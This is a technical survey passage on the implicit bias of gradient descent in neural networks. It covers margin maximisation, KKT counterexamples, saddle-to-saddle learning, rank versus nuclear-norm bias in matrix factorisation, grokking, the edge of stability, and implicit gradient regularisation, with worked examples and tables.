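The proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Turning lowers the loss while the length stays fixed, so it raises the smoothed margin γ̃. Lengthening multiplies every score by the same factor. The loss is a sum of positive terms exp(−score), so every score is at least ln(1/loss). As the weights lengthen, ln(1/loss) therefore grows by at least as large a proportion as ‖θ‖^L, and γ̃ cannot fall, so γ̃ strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. For ReLU networks the theorem covers only gradient flow, because the version for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network.

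The weights now grow even more slowly, like (ln t)^(1/L). If this rate held exactly for a four-layer network, the length of the weights at t = 10³ would not double until t = 10⁴⁸. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, and its normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs.

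The direction of the weights may not converge even if the margin keeps rising. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles for ever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from standard layers, such as linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They proved that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does the normalised margin of every training example. Their proof requires the network to be "definable", a technical condition that excludes functions that oscillate endlessly.

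### What the KKT conditions guarantee

The limiting direction has a connection to the network version of the margin problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. Lyu and Li proved that, after rescaling, any limit of the direction meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the problem. These conditions extend the idea of a zero gradient to problems with constraints. They require that every constraint holds and that

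θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) = 1

At a KKT point, no small change to the weights reduces their norm, to first order, while keeping every score at 1 or above. For a linear model, the KKT conditions are the conditions on ŵ given earlier, and they identify the best solution because the problem is convex. For a network, the constraints are not convex, and a KKT point may be a poor solution, much as a point with zero gradient may be a saddle.

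*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a counterexample with two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. The network has two hidden ReLU units and no biases. Suppose the first unit starts active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second unit receives no gradient, so it never changes. Gradient flow then tends to the direction in which the first unit has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, and the second has zero weights. With these weights, both inputs score 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1, and the squared weights add up to 8.

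A much better solution points each unit towards a different input. Both scores are again 1, but the squared weights add up to only about 3.9, so gradient flow ends with about half the largest possible normalised margin. Its limit is not a local optimum either. If the second unit supplies a small part δ of the score on the second input, its weights add about 0.97δ to the objective ½‖θ‖², but the first unit can then shrink, which reduces the objective by about 2δ. The limit still satisfies the KKT conditions because the second unit's output is a product of its input and output weights, so its first derivative is zero when those weights are zero.

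The gap between the two solutions can be arbitrarily large. For the inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the squared weights add up to 200 in the bad solution and about 4 in the good one. Vardi and colleagues note that the bad start has a fixed positive probability under standard random initialisation. With Gaussian weights and the original inputs, that probability is about 0.6%, and it falls as the network gets wider, because a wider network is more likely to have a unit that starts active on just one input. The example refutes a general guarantee but gives little evidence about how often wide networks get stuck.

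Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the largest margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, gradient flow converges to a local optimum, but not necessarily a global one, if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example. With shared weights, as in convolutional networks, this condition does not guarantee even a local optimum.

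Suboptimal KKT points also exist when the inputs are single numbers. In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) considered the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels. When the norm leaves out the biases, the smallest possible objective is 6, but there are KKT points with objectives of 7 and 11. A similar counterexample exists when the norm includes the biases. They also proved that, for datasets whose labels switch at least three times along the line, every KKT point is a global optimum if the network has an extra linear term whose weights do not count towards the norm. But that term makes the network non-homogeneous, so the theorems for homogeneous networks do not show that gradient flow reaches one of these points.

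### Residual connections and other non-homogeneous parts

Most practical networks are not homogeneous. For example, a residual connection adds a unit's input to its output, as in f = w·x + a max(0, w·x). Multiplying the weights by c multiplies the first term by c and the second by c². Biases and smooth activations such as GELU also break homogeneity. Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins of a DenseNet, a network with such connections and biases, also converged during training on CIFAR-10, and left the explanation as an open problem.

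Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, solved this problem for a broad class of networks. They call a network near-homogeneous if, roughly, its departure from exact homogeneity grows more slowly than its leading part as the weights grow. In the example above, the leading part is a max(0, w·x). The class includes networks with biases, residual connections and most common activations, and image classifiers such as ResNet without batch normalisation. For these networks, gradient flow on the exponential loss increases a modified margin, and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also differentiable, which excludes ReLUs, the limit meets the KKT conditions of a margin problem. The results also hold for gradient descent with any step size, if the network is twice differentiable and the loss is already small enough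 for that step size.

That margin problem involves only the leading part of the network. In the one-unit example, the residual term does not affect the limiting margin, although it may matter a great deal at the weight sizes that real training reaches.

The theorem also applies only late in training, once the average loss falls below e^(−p)/n. Here n is the number of examples, and p bounds how much the non-homogeneous part can contribute to the output at the current weights. If p were 20, the loss would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹/n. Cai and colleagues showed that weights meeting this condition exist whenever the leading part alone can separate the data, but their proof that training reaches such weights covers only a small two-layer network on symmetric, linearly separable data.

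The theorem does not apply to standard transformers, because normalisation layers and softmax attention fall outside the class it covers. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a related result, that in a minimal attention model trained with squared error, the attention weights can grow like ln t while aligning with a maximum-margin separator.

### When a larger margin lowers the test error

A linear classifier correctly labels any new input whose distance to some training example of its own class is less than the margin. In high dimensions most new inputs are farther away than that, but statistical bounds on the test error also improve as the margin grows relative to the size of the inputs. Wu and colleagues note that these bounds explain good generalisation when the dimension is moderate, the margin is large and the labels contain little noise. A larger margin can also protect against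 small changes to the input. Lyu and Li observed that training for longer noticeably increased how much they had to change an image before the network classified it differently, on both training and test images.

Gradient descent's tendency towards a large margin does not by itself ensure good generalisation. The theorems apply to any labels that the network can fit, including the random labels of Zhang and colleagues, on which test accuracy stays at the level of guessing. An explanation of generalisation must therefore rely on the size of the margin, which depends on the data.

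When labels are noisy, converging to the maximum-margin direction can hurt generalisation. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins control the direction of the weights, and these are likely to include the mislabelled ones. Wu and colleagues analysed linear classification with Gaussian inputs, at least as many dimensions as examples, and labels drawn at random from a logistic model, so that even the true weights w* make errors at a constant rate. For a broad class of such problems, gradient descent that stops early needs only polynomially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while any interpolant, including the one with the largest margin, needs exponentially many.

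Training to convergence also ruins the model's probability estimates. The expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity, because the weights keep growing and the model always misclassifies some new examples. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the excess error and excess loss were both small at a well-chosen stopping point and grew once gradient descent began to interpolate the training data.

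The theorems assume that training stops when the training loss reaches that of the true weights, or of a truncated version of them. This loss is unknown in practice, so the theorems show what a well-tuned stopping time can achieve. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) gives another guarantee of this kind for data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud.

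Early stopping acts much like an explicit penalty on the squared length of the weights. For any smooth convex loss, Wu and colleagues matched each point on the gradient descent path to the solution with a suitable penalty. The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. On noisy data, then, gradient descent benefits from its preference for small weights before the network fits every example, and continuing towards the maximum margin can undo that benefit.

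## Small initial weights: patterns are learned one at a time

The size of the initial weights matters more in a network with two or more layers than in linear regression. Large initial weights can put such a network in the kernel regime. With small initial weights, the network tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next strongest, and so on. We can follow this process exactly in a two-layer linear network.

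### One equation for each pattern

The network's output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. It can express only linear functions, but its loss is not convex because the two matrices are multiplied together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved for its training path under squared loss and gradient flow. They assumed whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Apart from a constant, the loss then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its singular value λ is the strength of the link.

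For one pattern, let a be the weight that carries its input direction into the hidden layer, and b the weight that carries the result to its output direction. The network has then learned the pattern with strength θ = ab, where θ is a single number and not the whole list of weights. Saxe and colleagues also assumed that each pattern starts with a hidden direction of its own, so that patterns do not interfere. Each pattern then has its own loss, ½(λ − ab)², and gradient flow gives

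da/dt = b(λ − ab)

db/dt = a(λ − ab)

These equations keep a² − b² constant, so if a and b start equal, they stay equal. The product rule gives dθ/dt = (a² + b²)(λ − θ) = 2θ(λ − θ), and measuring time in units half as long removes the 2:

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

The factor λ − θ is the remaining error. The factor θ makes a pattern grow in proportion to how much of it the network has already learned, so growth is slow at first and then explosive. From a starting value θ₀, the solution is

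θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1) e^(−λt))

and the pattern reaches half its strength at t = (1/λ) ln(λ/θ₀ − 1). Take a strong pattern with λ = 4 and a weak one with λ = 1, both starting at θ₀ = 0.001.

| Time t | Strong pattern (λ = 4) | Weak pattern (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| 2.1 | about 2 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 3.998 | 0.052 |
| 6.9 | 4.000 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.000 | 0.96 |

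The strong pattern is half learned at t ≈ 2.1, when the weak one is still near 0.008. The weak one is half learned at t ≈ 6.9. If training stops at t = 4, the network has learned almost all of the strong pattern and about 5% of the weak one, so W₂W₁ is nearly a rank-one matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which here is the number of patterns in the fit.

This ordering comes from having two layers. A single-layer model on the same data obeys dθ/dt = λ − θ, so both patterns are half learned at t ≈ 0.7 and grow in fixed proportion. In the two-layer model, a smaller initial value moves the learning times further apart. With θ₀ = 10⁻⁶, the patterns are half learned at t = 3.8 and 13.8, but each still takes as long as before to rise from 10% to 90% of its full strength.

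The assumption that each pattern starts with its own hidden direction is artificial, so Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights. The formula matched linear networks reasonably well, and also tanh networks on the same task, but they warned that agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

At zero weights the gradient of a two-layer network is zero, because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. Zero is a saddle, a point with no slope from which the loss still falls in some directions. Training that starts near it stays there for a long time, then leaves along the direction that grows fastest. Once the network has fitted a strong pattern, the weights that would fit a weaker one are still close to zero, so the network is near another saddle and progress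 slows again. The loss therefore alternates between plateaus and sudden drops. Researchers call this process saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, gave evidence that the same process occurs for more general losses on a matrix W = UUᵀ. Near zero, each direction in U grows exponentially at its own rate, so the fastest soon becomes much larger than the others and W is almost rank one. Gradient flow then approaches a rank-one stationary point. If that point does not minimise the loss over all matrices of this form, a second component grows in the direction that increases fastest there. They called this procedure greedy low-rank learning and argued that gradient flow follows it as the initial weights shrink to zero, under assumptions that include a single fastest-growing direction at each stage.

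Patterns are learned more distinctly one at a time in deeper networks. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that in a linear network with N layers whose initial weights are balanced across layers, each singular value of the product grows at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. The exponent is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and 4/3 for three. In the worked example, a three-layer network has learned only about 0.0022 of the weak pattern when the strong one is half learned, compared with 0.0079 for two layers. As the starting value shrinks, the factor by which the weak pattern has grown by then increases without limit in the two-layer network, but never exceeds about 2.4 in the three-layer network. Reducing the starting value from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ also multiplies the wait for the strong pattern by 1.8 with two layers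 and about 10 with three.

### Does gradient descent minimise a norm or the rank?

Matrix completion is the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as film ratings, from the known ones. Many completions can fit the known entries, so a solver needs a rule for choosing among them, and a natural rule is to choose the one with the lowest rank. Minimising the rank is computationally hard in general, so a standard method minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which recovers a low-rank matrix if enough entries are known.

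Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that gradient descent could recover a low-rank matrix without any such penalty. They took 300 random measurements of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2, each a weighted sum of its entries. They wrote the unknown matrix as UUᵀ, with U large enough to allow any rank, and ran gradient descent from near zero. It recovered the matrix, and the solution's nuclear norm was almost exactly the smallest possible for a matrix that fit the measurements. They conjectured that with tiny steps and initial weights tending to zero, gradient descent always converges to the minimum-nuclear-norm solution.

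They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute (the order of multiplication does not matter) and starting points proportional to the identity matrix. The fit then has the form exp(S) X₀ exp(S), where X₀ is the tiny starting matrix and S is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. S must become very large for the fit to reach ordinary size. Only the directions in which S is largest then contribute noticeably to the fit, which satisfies the conditions for a minimum of the nuclear norm. If the measurement matrices do not commute, the path no longer has this form and the proof does not apply.

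Arora and colleagues found that the proof extends to any number of layers, so depth should make no difference if the nuclear norm describes the bias in general. But in their experiments on 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, factorisations of depth 3 and 4 recovered the missing entries much better than those of depth 2 when few entries were known. In these cases, factorisations of every depth had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, but a lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank) and a better reconstruction. When many entries are known, the solutions of lowest norm and lowest rank coincide, so successful recovery does not show which one gradient descent favours.

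Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a two-by-two problem in which the two preferences conflict. The known entries are 1 at top right, 1 at bottom left and 0 at bottom right. The top-left entry w is missing:

| | |
|---|---|
| w | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Every completion has determinant w × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. Their difference is |w|, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(w² + 4).

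| w | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.099 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.010 | 100.02 |

Minimising the nuclear norm therefore gives w = 0. No completion has rank one, but the matrix approaches rank one as w goes to infinity.

Gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices cannot change the sign of the product's determinant if the initial weights are balanced across layers. Suppose the determinant starts positive, which happens with probability one half under common random initialisations. If the product's entries are w, p, q and r, reading along the rows, with w unknown, then wr must stay larger than pq. |w| must therefore grow without limit as training drives p and q towards 1 and r towards 0. For example, once each known entry is within 0.01 of its target, |w| must exceed 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. Every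 norm of the matrix goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while the effective rank falls towards 1.

This argument assumes that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for two layers starting from a positive multiple of the identity matrix, and observed it experimentally in other cases. The effect fades gradually as the bottom-right entry moves away from zero, and the guaranteed size of w is then finite. Strictly, the example does not contradict the 2017 conjecture, which applies only when the limiting solution exists. Li and colleagues gave a direct counterexample, in which gradient flow converges to a rank-one solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002 although another solution has a nuclear norm of 400.

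Low rank therefore describes the solutions that matrix factorisation reaches from small weights better than low norm does, though the greedy process may not always find the lowest rank. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (Razin, 2024) extends the result to certain networks with polynomial nonlinearities, using versions of rank for arrays with more than two dimensions. The extension does not cover ReLU networks.

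### How the initial scale sets the regime

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a model in which one number moves training continuously between the kernel and feature-learning regimes. Its output is linear in x, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

f(x) = Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ, with βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ²

This is a diagonal linear network, with separate hidden units for each input. All weights start at α, so the initial output is zero. Under gradient flow with squared loss, uⱼ and vⱼ change at equal and opposite relative rates, so their product stays at α². We can therefore write uⱼ = α exp(sⱼ) and vⱼ = α exp(−sⱼ), which gives βⱼ = 2α² sinh(2sⱼ). The list of exponents s stays in the span of the training inputs, as in the earlier proof for mirror descent. It follows that if training reaches an interpolant, this is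 the one that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σⱼ q(βⱼ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

When α is large, the arguments z are small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so training selects the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. When α is small, the arguments are large and q(z) is close to |z| ln|z|, so training selects the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

| Initial size α | Final coefficients β | Output on (0, 1) |
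|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.155) | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.016) | 0.016 |

The largest start reproduces the result of ordinary gradient descent from zero, and the smallest nearly reproduces that of coordinate descent.

Whether small initial weights help depends on the true function. If only r of the d true coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are Gaussian, the ℓ1 solution predicts well from on the order of r ln d examples, while the ℓ2 solution needs a number proportional to d. If most inputs matter, preferring sparse coefficients gives no such advantage.

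Reaching the ℓ1 limit can also require a very small α. If the input is instead (1.1, 1) and the label is 1.1, the smallest ℓ1 solution is (1, 0). With α = 0.01 the second coefficient is still about 0.32, and it falls to 0.1 only when α is near 5 × 10⁻⁶. Woodworth and colleagues proved that some two-layer problems require α to be exponentially small in the desired accuracy. With three or more layers, a polynomially small α is enough. The limit is ℓ1 at every depth, even though an explicit penalty on the squared weights would favour a different measure at each depth.

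Small initial weights also slow training, because the point where all weights are zero is a saddle point of the loss. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest initial scale at which the network still generalises. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initial weights were close to the boundary of the kernel regime.

The relative size of the layers' initial weights matters as well as their overall scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) analyses diagonal networks whose input and output weights start at different sizes. If one is 19 times the other, the network behaves like a balanced one whose initial product of input and output weights is about 9.5 times as large, which pushes it towards the kernel regime.

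### Grokking as a late change of regime

In some training runs, test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted the training set, then rises sharply. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this grokking. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level.

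One explanation is that the network first fits the data in the kernel regime and changes its features only later. We can calculate this for the diagonal network. Suppose it starts at α = 10 and trains with weight decay that shrinks every weight at a relative rate of 0.001 per unit of time. The product uⱼvⱼ then shrinks too, and at time t the network is close to the interpolant that a start of size 10 exp(−0.001t) would have selected. After a brief initial phase, the error on the training example stays below 0.001. The output on (0, 1) falls from about 1 early on to 0.92 at t ≈ 2,300, 0.155 at t ≈ 4,600 and 0.016 at t ≈ 6,900. If the true function uses only the first input, the test error remains high for thousands of time units after the network has fitted the training example, and then falls.

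Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that homogeneous networks with large initial weights and small weight decay stay near a kernel solution for a long time during training, then move abruptly towards a solution with a small norm or a large margin. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, showed that grokking can also occur without weight decay, using plain gradient descent on a two-layer network fitted to a polynomial. The network first found a kernel solution using its initial features, and its features adapted once the training loss was already low. Rescaling the network's output, which controls how fast features change, could lengthen or remove the delay before generalisation.

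This is good evidence that a late change of regime can cause grokking, but other mechanisms can produce similar curves. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed that a linear model, which has no features to change, can also have a delayed jump in test accuracy. Its test loss falls steadily, and accuracy jumps because it counts only predictions within a fixed tolerance.

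### What is proved for ReLU networks

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss on inputs that are perpendicular to one another. They proved that as the initial weights shrink to zero, training becomes a series of jumps between saddle points of the loss, with one hidden unit switching on at each jump. The result requires the width to be at least of order ln n for n training examples, but far below 2^(n/2).

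The only examples that pull on a tiny unit are those that activate it, that the network has not yet fitted, and whose labels have the same sign as the unit's output weight. The unit grows exponentially, at a rate set by the combined pull of these examples. The first unit to reach an appreciable size fits all its examples in one jump. The remaining units then turn towards the examples that are left. In a simulation with six hidden units and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the theory had predicted from the data and initial weights alone.

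This process usually misses the minimum-norm fit, which uses one unit for all the positive labels and another for all the negative ones. A unit that starts inactive on an example never becomes active on it, so gradient flow can find this fit only if some unit starts active on every positive example and another on every negative one. With 32 positive examples, a random unit has about one chance in four billion of starting active on all of them. The 2022 proof that gradient flow reaches the minimum-norm fit on perpendicular data assumed such units exist, which realistically requires a width exponential in n.

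At smaller widths, several units each have to fit some of the examples, which increases the norm. To fit four positive labels of 1, a single unit needs ½‖θ‖² = 2, where θ again stands for all the weights, while two units with two examples each need 2√2, or about 2.8. Town and colleagues proved that, for labels of similar size, the norm of the final fit is with high probability within a constant factor of the minimum. Their bound does not show how the excess shrinks as the network widens.

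Adding weight decay does not remove the problem. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier and Bowditch, 2025) showed that bad local minima are a negligible fraction of all local minima for two-layer ReLU networks with width of order min(n^d, 2^n), where d is the input dimension. Training from small initial weights can still end at a bad one.

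Deep networks also do not always learn patterns one at a time. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed deep networks with smooth activations, such as tanh, and a single output. When the target contains several patterns, the network leaves the first saddle by learning a single combination of them, in proportions that the target and the input covariance fix in advance. The length of this first plateau depends on how many layers start small. With two such layers, it grows like the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the initial scale. With r ≥ 3 small layers, it grows like ε^(−(r−2)), so making ε ten times smaller lengthens the plateau tenfold for r = 3 and a hundredfold for r = 4.

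In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied how deep homogeneous networks train near a saddle where some hidden units have zero weights. They proved that if training starts close enough to the saddle, it stays nearby long enough for the small weights to settle into a fixed direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved on to another saddle of the same kind, but they describe a proof for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

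## What step size and minibatch noise add

The results on small initial weights mostly describe gradient flow, but real training uses finite steps and usually minibatches. In linear regression, neither affects the final weights. In a neural network, both can affect them, because the loss curves more steeply around some interpolants than around others, and gradient descent with large steps cannot settle where the curvature is high.

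### Where gradient descent can settle

Take the one-weight loss L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Its gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηS) x(t)

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S to be below 2/η. Above this threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With S = 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.8 each step, and 20 steps reduce it to about 1% of its starting size. A step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2 each step, and 20 steps make it about 38 times as large.

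With many weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) takes the place of S. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, gradient descent behaves as it does in one dimension, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether it converges. A minimum is dynamically stable for step size η if its sharpness is at most 2/η. Dynamical stability differs from algorithmic stability, which concerns the effect of replacing a training example.

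A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this affects the choice of interpolant. Its output is abx, and the only training example has input 1 and label 1, so every pair with ab = 1 is an interpolant. The sharpness at an interpolant is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Write r = ab − 1 for the current error. One step changes a by −ηrb and b by −ηra, and multiplying out the squares shows that

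new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but finite steps shrink it, which makes the two weights more equal and the final minimum flatter. Starting from (2, 0):

| Step size η | Stability threshold 2/η | Final weights | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient flow | none | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 5 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 |
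| 0.5 | 4 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | (1.03, 0.97) | 2.00 |

The runs with step sizes 0.5 and 0.6 could not have settled where gradient flow ends, because the sharpness there exceeds their thresholds. The run with step size 0.4 could have settled there but ended at a flatter minimum.

### The edge of stability

If the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, every step lowers the loss. Min, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, review convergence proofs that build on this classical result. In neural networks, the sharpness usually does not stay below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. While the sharpness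 was below 2/η, it almost always rose, a tendency they called progressive sharpening. In a VGG, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

Finite steps stop this rise. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. For the rest of the run, the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss fell over long periods but often rose over short ones. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

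Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run made the sharpness immediately rise again until it reached the new threshold. A finite step size therefore limits sharpness but does not steadily pull the weights towards the flattest minimum. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, keeping the sharpness below this limit for a whole run requires steps too small to be practical.

The ceiling on sharpness does not affect every run. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in the infinitely wide kernel regime, where the Hessian barely changes. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness also tends to drop at the end of training, because the loss flattens as margins grow.

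### What holds the sharpness at the threshold

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the mechanism in the third-order terms of the loss, which the usual quadratic approximation ignores. Suppose the weights are in a valley, with z the position along its floor and x the distance from the floor. The loss is then roughly ℓ(z) + ½S(z)x², where ℓ is the loss on the floor and S is the curvature across the valley. Its slope along the valley is

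ℓ′(z) + ½x²S′(z)

The second term pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley, whichever wall they are on, and it grows with the square of the oscillation's size. High curvature thus causes an oscillation that lowers the curvature.

For a general loss, let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η and x the displacement along the top eigenvector. Damian and colleagues derived the approximate dynamics

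x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η(α − ½βx(t)²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². While x is small, y rises steadily. Once y is positive, x flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When |x| passes √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall, and it keeps falling until y is negative and the oscillation dies down. Then the cycle begins again. Under assumptions that include progressive sharpening and a single eigenvalue at the threshold, they proved that gradient descent stays close to a procedure that minimises the loss subject to the sharpness being at most 2/η. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyses a simple function on which training ends with sharpness just below 2/η.

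In practice several eigenvalues often sit at the threshold together, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore modelled only the time-averaged path. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the average displacement x is zero but the average of x² is some σ², so the averaged weights follow

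dθ/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness constant at 2/η:

σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S) / ‖∇S‖²

Substituting it removes the component of ∇L along ∇S. The averaged weights therefore move along the surface where the sharpness equals 2/η, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The same method works for any number of eigenvalues at the threshold.

The derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted far from them. The formula for σ² also matched the measured size of the oscillations. Central flows do not explain why the sharpness rises (progressive sharpening), which Cohen and colleagues describe as theoretically unexplained.

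### The hidden penalty on the gradient

The edge of stability cannot explain why the two-weight run with step size 0.4 ended at a flatter minimum than gradient flow, since both endpoints were stable. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, traced this effect to the difference between a step and a smooth path. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights to

θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + …

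where H is the Hessian. A step of gradient descent moves them only to θ − η∇L. For a flow to imitate the step, it needs the extra velocity −½ηH∇L, which cancels the last term. Because ∇‖∇L‖² = 2H∇L, this velocity equals −(η/4)∇‖∇L‖². Gradient descent therefore approximately follows gradient flow on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

This reduces the mismatch per step from order η² to order η³. In the two-weight model, the modified flow shrinks a² − b² at the relative rate ηr². Over a time η, this matches the exact rule's factor of 1 − η²r² up to higher-order terms.

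The penalty is zero at every interpolant, so it cannot make one a better minimum than another or help training escape a local minimum. It affects which interpolant training reaches by changing the path. Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly and found that it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the effect can be useful.

The penalty's importance at ordinary step sizes is less clear. In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues found that below the edge of stability, the penalty only slightly improved the match with gradient descent. It failed at the edge, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. For full-batch training with large steps, the sharpness term from the oscillations seems to matter more.

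### The extra term from minibatches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD that passes once through m minibatches per epoch. Averaged over all orders of the minibatches, the weights after an epoch lie close to the path of gradient flow on

L + (η/4) ‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

where Lₖ is the loss on minibatch k. The extra term penalises regions where the gradient varies from one minibatch to another. It arises because each minibatch's gradient acts on weights that the earlier minibatches have already moved. Averaging over orders counts every pair of different minibatches but never pairs a minibatch with itself, and the missing pairs produce the penalty. For small minibatches of B examples, the size of the penalty is proportional to η/B, which fits the common practice of raising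 the step size in proportion to the batch size.

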